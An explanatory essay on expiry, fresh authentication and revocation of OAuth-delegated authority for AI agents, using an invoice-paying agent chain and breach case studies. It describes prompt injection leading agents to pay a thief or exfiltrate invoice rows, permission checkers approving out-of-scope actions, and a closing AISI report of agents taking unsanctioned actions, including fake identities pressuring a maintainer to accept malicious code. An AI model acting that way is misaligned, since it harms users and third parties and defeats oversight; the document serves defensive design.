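# Expiry, fresh authentication and revocation for high-risk AI agent actions

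## How an AI agent receives authority and passes it on

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and the surrounding software carries them out, such as querying a database, sending a message or paying a bill. A person or organisation, called the principal, delegates most of the authority the agent uses, and the agent may delegate part of it to other agents. Expiry, fresh authentication and revocation limit this delegated authority. Expiry ends it after a set time, fresh authentication makes a risky action wait until the user proves again that they are present, and revocation ends the authority before it expires. Most of the mechanisms now in use build on OAuth, a family of standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that gives one application limited access to a person's account on another service.

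Suppose a finance manager lets an agent handle the company's supplier invoices. This invoice agent delegates reading each invoice's amount, due date and bank details to a reading agent, and paying what is due to a payment agent. An invoice for $4,800 arrives from a furniture supplier.

### From approval to payment

Before OAuth, the manager would have had to give the invoice agent a password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of the core standard, lists the drawbacks of sharing passwords this way. The application had to store the password, typically in cleartext. It got far more access to the account than it needed, and the owner couldn't limit how long that access lasted. To cut off one application, the owner had to change the password, which cut off all the others too.

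Under OAuth, the invoice agent sends the manager's browser to an authorization server, the system that records what agents may do and issues their credentials. The agent requests two scopes, or named permissions, such as `invoices:read` and `payments:create`. The manager signs in on that server, so the agent never receives the password, and then reviews and approves the request. The recorded approval is called the grant here, although Hardt and colleagues use "authorization grant" more narrowly, for the credential that an application exchanges for a token. The authorization server returns a temporary code through the browser, and the agent exchanges it for an access token, the credential it will present with each request.

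Access tokens usually last minutes or hours. The authorization server may also issue a longer-lived credential, called a refresh token, so that the manager does not have to approve access again each time an access token expires. The agent uses the refresh token only to obtain new access tokens with the same or narrower scope. It sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, never to the services where it does its work.

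For the furniture invoice, the reading agent returns its figures and the payment agent prepares a payment of $4,800. The request first passes through a tool gateway, a checkpoint between agents and tools that allows or refuses each call, and then reaches the company's payment service. OAuth calls this service a resource server, meaning one that holds the data or performs the action and checks the token. It must confirm that the token is genuine and unexpired, that the authorization server issued it for this service alone, and that its scope covers payments. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used interface between models and tools, divides the work in much the same way. The authorization server establishes who is asking and what they were granted, and the resource server then checks whether the token is valid there and whether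 local policy allows the call. If every check passes, the payment service makes the payment.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) applies the same pattern to tools in general. The 28 July 2026 version of its *Authorization* specification defines a protected tool server as an OAuth resource server. The agent's software must attach a token to every HTTP request, and the server must reject any token that the authorization server did not issue for that server. However, authorization is optional in MCP, so a tool server with none of these checks can still conform.

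A resource server can verify a token by asking the authorization server about it or, if the token carries its own contents under a digital signature, by checking the signature itself. Hardt and colleagues present a related simplification as one of OAuth's benefits, which is that the authorization server evaluates its policies only when it creates a token, and the resource server only has to validate the token. This makes services fast, but it also means that a decision made at 9:00 can still govern a payment at 9:50, regardless of what the manager has learned since.

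The tool gateway is one place to check whether an agent's authority is still valid. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, recommends separating the component that intercepts a request from the service that decides whether to permit it. A gateway that intercepts requests can distinguish the user from the agent and record both. It can also swap the agent's token for the plain API key that an older service expects. The older service then receives only the key, so the gateway is the last point at which anyone can check the agent's own authority.

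### Whose name is on the token

Two tokens can permit the same payment and differ in whom they name. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard since January 2020, distinguish impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation the token names only the manager, in its `sub` (subject) field, and as far as the payment service can tell the manager is making the payment. Under delegation the token names the manager in `sub` and the agent in a second field, `act` (actor). A delegation token for the furniture invoice might contain the following:

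```json
{
  "sub": "manager@company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

The `aud` (audience) field identifies the service that should accept the token, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The outer `act` identifies the agent now making the request, and the `act` nested inside it identifies the agent that handed over the work. Without the two `act` fields, this would be an impersonation token.

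The nested entry only records earlier actors. Jones and colleagues forbid a service to base an access decision on those actors; it may consider only the top-level fields and the current actor. A payment service that follows this rule cannot use the nested entry to reject the payment, even if the invoice agent, one step back, has since lost its authority. Another part of the system has to respond to that loss of authority.

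Impersonation is worse, because the token may contain nothing that lets a service block the payment agent while still serving the manager. Another field can sometimes help. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as an ordinary OAuth client and identifies it in `client_id`, the name under which the application is registered, with the user in `sub`. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, objects that `client_id` identifies a registration, not necessarily the agent at work. If a vendor registers its invoice product once and runs all three agents under that registration, they share a `client_id`. The objection seems right for the invoice case, where the reading agent and the payment agent should have quite different powers. McGuinness proposes a fuller `act` field with the same structure in every kind of token,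 but so far this is one person's draft, submitted in April 2026.

### Handing authority to another agent

The easiest way for the invoice agent to give the payment agent a token is to share its own. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, each further agent in a chain either reuses the original token, which gives it more power than its job needs, or has no token, which leaves no record of its authority. The article's author is developing a credential format to fill this gap and so has some reason to overstate it. But standards writers also object to sharing tokens. Kasselman and colleagues describe a tool forwarding an agent's token to the services behind it as an anti-pattern, because this raises the risk of theft, and MCP forbids tool servers to accept or pass on tokens meant for anyone else.

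It is better to give each agent less authority than the one before it had, which is called attenuation. One way to do this is token exchange. The invoice agent sends the authorization server its own access token as the "subject token", which identifies the person it is acting for, and an "actor token", which identifies the payment agent. It names the payment service as the target and requests only `payments:create`. The server validates both tokens and may also check the subject token's `may_act` field, which identifies who is eligible to act for the manager. It then issues a new token for the payment agent to use. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a web service exchanges a token it has received for one that is valid at a single backend service for one minute.

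The standard allows the new token to be narrower than the old one but does not require it, so whether authority narrows depends on what the agent requests and what the authorization server's policy permits. The exchange happens once and does not tightly link the two tokens. Jones and colleagues leave it to each deployment to decide whether revoking the old token should affect the new one. If the manager withdraws the invoice agent's authority, the payment agent's token may well keep working until it expires.

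The alternative is to narrow a token locally. With formats such as macaroons and Biscuits, the invoice agent adds restrictions to the token it holds and hands over the restricted copy without contacting the authorization server. According to South, this avoids the delay of token exchange but loses its centralized policy and simpler revocation, leaving no clear way to withdraw copies that agents have already passed on.

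The O'Reilly article describes a payment chain much like the manager's, with a payer, a bookkeeping agent and a banking agent, and says that only the banking agent should be able to move money. Attenuation alone can't ensure this, because an agent that can only narrow its authority must already hold whatever it passes on. If the invoice agent passes down `payments:create` by narrowing its own token, it can pay invoices as well. To prevent this, the authorization server would have to issue the payment agent's permission separately.

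### What agents change

Ordinary software exchanged tokens long before language models could call tools. The first thing agents add is speed. South gives the example of an advertising agent told in one line to shift budget towards the ads that attract the most clicks. It might make hundreds of calls in a few seconds, pausing campaigns and transferring funds. Nobody can carefully approve each call, and a one-hour token covers a great many of them. Similarly, a payment agent working through a month-end batch may have made the remaining payments by the time the manager spots a mistake in the first.

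Tasks also continue after the user stops paying attention to them. The Agentic AI Foundation observes that traditional OAuth deployments often assume fairly short interactions, whereas South describes an agent that spends days or weeks setting up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits. The invoice agent might hold an invoice for a month until it falls due. By then the manager who approved the grant could be on leave or in another job. The refresh token can let the agent keep its access throughout that time, so a thief who obtains it may be able to use it for far longer than an access token.

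Some agents create other agents while they work. The manager approved one invoice agent and never saw a list of its helpers, because none existed yet. In South's paper, a service at the end of the chain must be able to verify every step back to the original user, and permissions must shrink along the way.

A conventional application acts on a button press or a form, but an AI agent can take instructions from the documents, images and emails it is working on. An attacker can plant text in them that the model treats as a command, which is called prompt injection. Kasselman and colleagues say that the language model must have no access to the agent's credentials, which the surrounding software should hold instead. This prevents a malicious invoice from causing the model to reveal a token, but the model can still request a payment that the token permits. If a hidden line in the PDF gives new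 bank details for the furniture supplier, the payment agent may send $4,800 to a thief under a valid token with the right scope and an accurate `act` field.

Splitting the work helps somewhat because the reading agent has no permission to pay. Injected text that takes over that agent can still cause it to pass on false bank details. Bu (2026), commenting on the draft by Kasselman and colleagues on an IETF mailing list, points out that the component that uses the credentials can enforce a narrower policy even when injected text has disrupted the model's planning. For the manager's company, such a policy might restrict payments to bank accounts already on file.

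### Where existing OAuth is enough

South concluded in October 2025 that existing OAuth works well inside a single trust domain while the user is present. A trust domain is a set of systems for which one authority authenticates users and authorizes access. For example, an office assistant might look up customer records, update a project tool and search the company's knowledge base, all through the same identity provider and administrators. The manager's agents also fit this description if the payment service belongs to the company and the manager is at work. OAuth works less well when an agent continues without the user, delegates to other agents, works across organisations, or serves several people with different permissions. South describes revocation in chains of agents as "largely unsolved".

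Standards bodies have since specified a way to close part of the gap between organisations. Suppose the payment service has to call the company's bank, which runs its own authorization server. Under a specification for "identity chaining", the payment service exchanges its token at the company's authorization server for a short-lived signed credential addressed to the bank. The bank's authorization server validates the credential and issues its own access token, so a manager who withdraws authority now has to reach both authorization servers. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) reported in August that the IETF had approved the specification to become a Proposed Standard.

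Much of the rest is unsettled. The charter in the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), approved in June, makes delegation to automated agents an official task of the OAuth working group. DeCock cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to that group. By September, the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which puts it further along than most such drafts.

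The manager has to decide when the invoice agent's authority ends if nobody acts, and which payments must wait until the manager has authenticated again or approved them. The manager also has to decide how a withdrawal of authority will reach the payment agent, the payment service and the bank before their tokens expire, for example after discovering at noon that a forged invoice has misled the invoice agent. Settling one of these questions does not settle the others. A token that is hours from expiry and has not been revoked can still be a poor basis for sending $200,000 to a new supplier. Confirming that payment with a fresh sign-in does not revoke a token that leaked last week.

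## Setting how long an agent's authority lasts

Suppose the authorization server gives the invoice agent access tokens that last five minutes and a refresh token that lasts 90 days. If the manager approves the grant on 1 December, the agent can fetch a new access token every five minutes until 1 March, up to 25,920 times, without the manager seeing any of these renewals. A stolen access token works for at most five minutes. Despite that limit, a thief who copies the refresh token, along with any secret the agent uses to identify itself, can keep paying invoices in the manager's name for the rest of the 90 days.

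### Five separate lifetimes

At least five things in this arrangement can end at different times. The lengths here are only examples.

| What ends | Example length | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | 5 minutes | Services reject it, and the agent needs a new one |
| Refresh token | 90 days | The agent gets no more access tokens without a new approval |
| Login session | 8 hours | The manager must sign in again to approve anything, but the agent usually carries on |
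| Grant | Until the manager withdraws it | The authorization server should issue no more tokens under it |
| Agent's identity | Until an administrator removes it | The agent can't identify itself to the authorization server under any grant |

An agent's refresh token still works after a manager signs out, though the manager may assume that the agent has stopped too. The limits can also add up. An older version of Salesforce's developer documentation describes an app with a one-hour refresh token and a user who works for two hours. The user does not have to sign in again after the first hour, because the app needs the refresh token only after the current session ends. In general, an agent that renews just before its refresh token expires keeps its access for one more access-token lifetime.

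Providers also set the lifetime of a refresh token in different ways. ServiceNow, a maker of workflow software, describes tokens that expire a fixed number of days after issue, tokens whose life extends with each use, and tokens that last until someone revokes them. If each use adds 30 days, the token of an invoice agent that runs every morning never expires.

Older Salesforce documentation gives "valid until revoked" as the default. Salesforce's *Use the Default Connected App Securely* now recommends that refresh tokens last 90 days or less and access tokens 15 minutes, but in the default app it describes, neither expires unless an administrator changes the settings. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* describes another control, which ends refresh tokens that have been idle for 30 days. This removes forgotten connections but doesn't stop an agent or a thief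 who uses the token every week.

### Checking an expiry time

A resource server compares the token's `exp` field with its own clock. If that clock runs two minutes slow, the server accepts the token for two minutes too long. Most services also add some leeway on purpose, so that a slightly fast clock doesn't cause them to reject good tokens. The last moment at which a service accepts a token is therefore

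latest acceptance = `exp` + leeway + the amount by which the service's clock runs slow.

*Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026), a draft credential format for chains of agents, recommends that services allow up to 60 seconds of leeway for clock error and forbids more than 300. A 300-second leeway would double the life of a five-minute token, and a 60-second leeway would turn a 30-second token into a 90-second one. Making a token's lifetime much shorter than the leeway therefore gains little.

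### Expiry along a delegation chain

When one agent passes authority to another, the new credential should expire no later than the one it came from. Yakung writes the rule as

child's expiry = min(requested expiry, parent's expiry).

Every parent got its own expiry in the same way, so no credential can last beyond the earliest expiry above it. Suppose the payment agent needs a third agent, a currency agent, to convert euros for a foreign invoice.

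| Time | Event | Requested expiry | Actual expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The invoice agent receives a one-hour token | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| 9:20 | It delegates to the payment agent for 30 minutes | 9:50 | 9:50 |
| 9:40 | The payment agent delegates to the currency agent for one hour | 10:40 | 9:50 |

Under the rule, the payment agent and the currency agent both stop at 9:50. Otherwise, the currency agent could keep converting money for 50 minutes after the payment agent had lost its authority. The invoice agent still has ten minutes and can delegate again, but only until 10:00. If it renews its own token, the tokens it has already handed out keep their original expiry times.

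The rule only sets an upper limit. Yakung's format has a default lifetime of one hour and a maximum of 24. In the draft's example, an email agent with a 24-hour credential delegates to a summarising agent five minutes later. The summarising agent gets the remaining 23 hours and 55 minutes, presumably far more than it needs to summarise email. The rule also has to cover refresh tokens. If the currency agent received its own refresh token with no cap, it could renew its credential at 9:50.

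The cap does not make descendant tokens expire when their parent is revoked, although Yakung's ACAP draft says it effectively does, even if nobody checks whether the descendants have been revoked. If the manager revokes the invoice agent's token at 9:25, the payment agent's token still carries an expiry of 9:50, and a service that checks only the expiry will accept it for another 25 minutes. The service would catch this if it also checked the draft's separate list of revoked credentials. ACAP is one person's proposal with an early open-source implementation, and the draft gave its expiry date as 27 September 2026.

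### Leases

Authority that lapses unless its holder renews it is a much older idea than OAuth. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) applied it to computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. The server granted each computer a lease on a file, a promise that for a limited time nobody would change the file without that computer's consent. If the computer crashed, the server didn't have to reach it and could allow the change once the lease ran out.

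Gray and Cheriton faced the same trade-off as the manager's company. Shorter leases reduced waiting after a crash but required more renewals. Leases also depended on clocks that roughly agreed, since a computer with a slow clock could keep using a lease after it had expired on the server. Heartbeats, the regular signals that maintain an agent's authority in some newer designs, come from the same idea.

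An access token with a refresh token behind it works like a lease only if the authorization server decides at each renewal whether the agent should still have that authority. The server could check, for example, whether the manager still works there and whether the invoice is still open. If it checks only that the refresh token is genuine, the authority lasts as long as someone keeps renewing it, and that could be a thief who has stolen the token.

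### Tasks that run for hours or days

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that a token can outlive its task or expire in the middle of it. If tokens last one hour, an agent that completes a payment in four minutes keeps unneeded authority for another 56 minutes, while an agent running a 90-minute month-end batch loses its authority 30 minutes before the batch finishes.

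Refresh tokens are the usual remedy for the long batch, and the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol clarifies how agents' software should ask for them. If the authorization server lists a scope called `offline_access`, the software may request that scope to ask for a refresh token. The authorization server decides whether to issue one, so the software must not assume that it will. Tool servers should not list `offline_access` among the scopes they require, since they never use refresh tokens. The text grew out of a February proposal, *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance* (Dawson, 2026).

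*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) presents these changes as support for long-running agent work and notes that none of the underlying concepts is new. The changes usefully specify how to request a refresh token. But MCP's refresh-token rules set no maximum lifetime and don't tie the token to a task, so compliant software can keep a 90-day refresh token after a four-minute job.

An agent's software must also handle failed renewals. An MCP server must answer an expired token with a 401 error, so the payment agent may get this error at payment 61 of 90. The agent needs a record of the 60 payments it has made, or it may pay some suppliers twice when it resumes.

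Another approach is to issue credentials for one task and end them when the task ends. In Yakung's format, each human instruction starts a new tree of credentials, which all carry the same task number and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the instruction's text. When the payment is complete, the company could revoke the root credential, which under the draft's rules would also put all its descendants on the revocation list. The company would have to arrange this itself, because the draft logs when an agent completes its work but does not make completion a reason for revocation.

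The 24-hour maximum still works for an invoice that isn't due for a month, because the agent needs no authority while it waits. It can store the due date, let its credentials expire and, on that date, request permission to pay. If the manager has left the company by then, the request will fail and somebody else will have to decide, which is probably what the company would want.

### Authority that changes partway through a task

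Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, calls the problem of keeping authorization decisions valid throughout a long task "temporal validity". Tallam writes the decision as a function auth(*s*, *r*, *t*), which allows or denies subject *s* access to resource *r* at time *t*. The decision can change over time even when the subject and resource stay the same.

Say the invoice agent starts a five-step job at 9:00. It reads the invoice, matches it to a purchase order, checks the supplier's bank details, prepares the payment and, at 9:50, pays. At 9:30 the company takes away the manager's right to approve payments. Tallam distinguishes three times at which a system could check authority:

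- **At the start.** This is simple, but the payment at 9:50 goes through on a permission that ended at 9:30.
- **At each access.** The payment service refuses at step five. The job stops partway, and somebody may have to undo the earlier steps.
- **At completion.** The system checks before it returns results to the person who asked. This can keep a confidential report from someone who has lost access to it, though it wastes the work that went into the report.

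Tallam calls when to check an agent's authority a governance decision, but leans towards checking at each access when agents work at machine speed. This seems clearly right for payments, because a check at completion comes after the money has gone.

If a service checks only the token, a five-minute lifetime means its information about the manager's rights is at most about five minutes out of date, but only if the authorization server rechecks those rights at every renewal.

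*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives three ways an action can lose its authorization while the credential remains valid: another agent has spent the full amount, an earlier attempt has already succeeded, or someone has revoked the grant. The paper proposes recording which version of the grant authorized each operation and checking whether that grant is still in force. If the manager lowers the payment limit after the agent has prepared a payment, the payment service can detect that the payment was prepared under an older version and check again. The service also has to check the remaining amount and reserve it in a single step, or two payment agents could both claim the same $4,800.

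Tallam reports one related failure from a production system. A gateway was supposed to confine each session to one workspace. When it couldn't attach a session to its workspace, it silently fell back to a global login, and later requests reached material outside the workspace. No attacker was involved. The engineers changed the gateway so that the request fails instead. Tallam classes this as a failure of temporal validity, although it could equally count as bad error handling, and Tallam doesn't say how often it happened. Still, sessions will often expire in a system with short lifetimes, so how the system handles expired sessions is important.

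### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chatbot that the sales-software company Salesloft provides for corporate websites. Many customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce databases. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the company said the intruders had access to its GitHub account between March and June. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for its customers' connections.

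Attackers stole data from Salesforce databases from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's account of the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). On 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Larsen said over 700 organisations were potentially affected, as Enterprise Security Tech reported in *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

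The attackers had also taken tokens for a separate email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google announced that it had revoked those tokens on 28 August, eight days after the Salesforce connections were cut off.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline of the attack. The attacker first logged in to its Salesforce database on 12 August, returned several times to study it, and on 17 August exported the text of its support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. In a notice on 20 August, Salesloft told customers to reconnect Drift but did not mention any token theft (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was affected. It then disabled the Drift account and revoked Drift's client ID and secrets, which ended the application's identity as well as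 its tokens. The stolen text contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens that customers had put in support messages. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no suspicious use of them.

Neither Google nor Cloudflare gives the lifetime of the Drift tokens, so any estimate of what shorter ones would have prevented is rough. Fifteen-minute access tokens would not have stopped the export, which took less than four minutes. They would have kept a thief who copied only an access token on 12 August from returning on the 17th, but a thief with a refresh token could have used it to get new access tokens. Google advised customers to shorten their Salesforce session timeouts, but that would not keep out a thief with a refresh token either.

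A 90-day limit on refresh tokens would have helped a little. If customers had approved their connections at evenly spread times, about one token in nine would have expired during the ten days from 8 to 18 August. The 30-day idle limit would probably have made no difference for a chatbot in regular use. An intruder who still has access to an application's token store can also copy each new token as it arrives. Shorter lifetimes for the 104 API tokens would have helped more, because a thief can't use an expired token found in an old support message.

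### The Vercel and Context.ai incident

The incident at Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, began with an office suite from Context.ai. The suite, launched in June 2025, had AI agents that could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud environment and shut down both the environment and the product. It learned only on 19 April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown.

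According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and decrypted customers' environment variables, which often hold passwords and keys. The attacker could read only the variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel says the attack affected a "limited subset" of customers and a small number of accounts that it found later, but gives no total. It closed the incident on 16 October. Trend Micro traces the start of the attack to malware at Context.ai in about February, roughly two months before the disclosure.

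Neither company says whether the stolen credential was an access token or a refresh token, how long it was valid, when the attacker first used it or when it was revoked. A one-hour access token would have expired if the attacker waited a few weeks to use it. But a short lifetime would not have helped if the attacker took over the employee's account within minutes, because the attacker would no longer have needed the token. A narrower grant than "Allow All" might have helped in both cases.

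Context.ai closed the servers that held the tokens in March, but this did not invalidate the tokens, because Google decides whether a Google token is valid. The employee's grant should have ended when the product did. Vercel similarly warns its customers that they must replace exposed secrets before deleting a project or account, because the secrets may still give access to other systems afterwards.

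### What short lifetimes cost

Halving a token's life doubles the number of renewals. An agent that works for eight hours needs 8 one-hour tokens or 96 five-minute tokens. Moving 1,000 such agents from one-hour to five-minute tokens raises the number of renewals from 8,000 to 96,000, or a little over three per second. A large provider could easily handle this load, but the agents' dependence on the authorization server is harder to avoid. If the server is down for ten minutes, every agent with five-minute tokens stops, while most agents with one-hour tokens keep working.

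Some interruptions come from outdated expiry records. ServiceNow records a refresh token's expiry date when the user first authorizes the connection and by default doesn't update it later. If the provider extends the token with each use, ServiceNow can list the token as expired while the provider would still accept it. Other interruptions come from slow approvals. Under Yakung's draft, if a person approves a delegation after the parent credential has expired, the issuer must reject it. With the default lifetime of one hour, even a short delay in approval can stop the task.

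Surapani and colleagues warn that asking users to reauthorize too often tires them and encourages them to grant broad permissions. A manager who has to approve the invoice agent five times in a morning will be tempted to stop the requests by giving it a permanent refresh token with every permission. The company can reduce that temptation by setting different lifetimes for different permissions. The reading agent could renew its access to invoices for weeks without asking for approval, while permission to pay would end with each batch.

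## Choosing which actions must wait for a person

The invoice agent can make hundreds of calls in a day, and few of them need the manager's attention. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic used its own model to classify 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents. Only 0.8%, about 8,000, appeared irreversible, but nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo. The manager's company has to identify the few dangerous calls its own agent makes and hold them until a person approves them or authenticates again.

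### What makes an action risky

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for limiting what AI systems do unsupervised in software work, ranks reversibility first among five criteria because an error that someone can undo does only limited harm. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a strict test for undoing an action exactly. The system must hold a full record of the earlier state, the principal must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Correcting a typo in a supplier's address passes this test. A $4,800 payment fails because the company needs the bank or the supplier to return the money. An email to the wrong supplier fails even if the agent later deletes it.

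Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes. They put 333 in the safest class, for read-only tools, and 115, about a fifth, in the most severe, which includes any intended disclosure to outsiders. In Anthropic's sample, under 1% of calls looked irreversible. The two samples differ, but agents probably have access to many dangerous tools that they seldom use.

An irreversible action can still be harmless. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating how agents handle risk, gives the example of permanently deleting cache files that nobody needs. It therefore scores other factors separately:

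- **Value:** a transfer of $500,000 can do more harm than one of $500.
- **Reach:** an action may touch one supplier or all of them, and other systems may depend on what it changes.
- **Sensitivity:** health records need more protection than operating logs.

Departure from the task is harder to detect, because it may not show in the action itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who knows what the user asked for and how the agent built the file can see that it should not be sent.

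### Three ways to decide

Suppose the company considers three policies, with numbers invented for illustration. Under a fixed list, every call to the payment tool or the deletion tool waits for a person. Under threshold rules, a payment waits if it exceeds $10,000 or goes to an account not on file, and a file waits if it would take more than 100 supplier records outside the company. Under a risk score, the gateway gives each request 0 to 2 points each for irreversibility, value, reach, sensitivity and departure from the task, and the request waits if its total is 4 or more.

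| Action | Fixed list | Thresholds | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the furniture invoice | Proceeds | Proceeds | Proceeds (1) |
| Pay $4,800 to the furniture supplier's account on file | Waits | Proceeds | Proceeds (2) |
| Change the furniture supplier's bank details | Proceeds | Proceeds | Waits (5) |
| Email 300 suppliers' bank details to an outside accountant | Proceeds | Waits | Waits (7) |
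| Pay $200,000 to a new supplier | Waits | Waits | Waits (4) |

The policies agree only on the first and last actions. The fixed list stops every routine payment but lets the email through, because the email uses neither listed tool. The threshold rules are less disruptive but miss the change of bank details, which has no dollar amount. A thief can therefore get past the check on new accounts: once a forged invoice has led the agent to replace the supplier's details with the thief's, the account is already on file and the $4,800 payment goes through. Thresholds also need a running total, or an agent could send $201,600 in 21 payments of $9,600.

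The score catches the change of details, which gets 2 points for reach because it redirects every later payment, 2 for departing from the task and 1 for sensitivity. But adding up unlike factors can let through an action that is serious on only some of them. The $200,000 payment gets 2 points for irreversibility, 2 for value and none for anything else, so if the company raised the cut-off to 5, that payment would go ahead while the change of details still waited. Waghmare and Sufi avoid this by classifying each action by its worst effect.

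Scores can also vary when a language model computes them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a model label 20 tools by what they could do, ten times each. The ten clear cases got the same labels every time, but five of the ten difficult ones got different action labels between runs. Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, looks for such changes when testing its automated reviewer and usually takes them as a sign that the policy or prompt is too vague.

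A rule can use the history of a session without relying on a model. Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's guard treats any outgoing call as most severe unless every destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded agent runs to compare the guard with a simpler rule that stops every call that writes. In the 29 attacks they could trace to a specific action, the guard stopped that action every time, while the simpler rule stopped it in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. The guard stopped the 11 additional attacks because it treats visiting a web page as a way data might leak out, so its advantage may not carry over to agents that don't browse.

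Products already mix these methods. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Cursor estimates risk and asks only above a threshold, and its administrators can allow an action, warn the user, require step-up authentication or deny it. For invoices, a short list and a few thresholds seem the better base, because the manager can read them and predict which actions will wait. A risk score could then make more actions wait, but never release one that the list holds back.

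### Who makes the classification

In *Recursive Governance* (2026), a risk framework with examples from finance, the head of the business line assigns each agent's impact score and the chief risk officer countersigns it. In the invoice case, the finance department would decide that a change of bank details is dangerous, a second person would approve that decision, and the tool gateway would enforce it.

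The tool's maker can also describe its risk. The MCP specification lets a tool server label its tools as read-only or destructive, with a warning that clients should not trust these labels unless they trust the server. Waghmare and Sufi compared the labels with their own classes for 481 tools and found that 118 differed. In 20 cases the maker's label would have let a call proceed where their class required approval, and in 41 cases the label would have required approval where their class did not. Their classes are not a firm standard either. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 of the ratings matched.

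The agent's own account of its action is even weaker evidence. If planted text has misled the model, its explanation will probably repeat the mistake, and an overeager agent can give a plausible reason for going too far. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate model that approves or blocks actions by the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from this checker so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. It also hides tool outputs, which could contain an attacker's text. When Anthropic included both, the checker did worse on a test set of overeager actions. But without them, the checker can't always tell where a detail came from, such as the number of a job the agent wants to cancel.

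A checker still needs a clear statement of what the principal authorized. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on everyday operations tasks such as deleting old files. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the task, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. Stronger models did not reliably help. The problem was mainly that the requests were incomplete, since 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' output. For instance, a request to delete old files might not say that colleagues' files were off limits.

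The researchers then added a sentence to each request saying which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. With that sentence, the checkers wrongly approved 8–26% of those 132 actions, down from 67–92%, and blocked fewer legitimate actions. In 384 runs where the agents redid the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions. The researchers took the wording from the benchmark's answers, so a busy manager's version would probably work less well. Even so, a sentence like "pay approved invoices from suppliers on file, and do not edit supplier records" takes little time to write.

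### When permission exceeds intention

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most were part of one agent's sustained attempt to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, using fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

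The agents used internet access that AISI had deliberately given them for downloading tools. None broke out of its sandbox, the isolated environment that kept it away from AISI's other systems. A control that checked only whether the agents could use the internet would therefore have allowed all 19 actions. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within its limits, but agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. AISI doesn't yet know to what extent the agents believed they were still in a fictional test.

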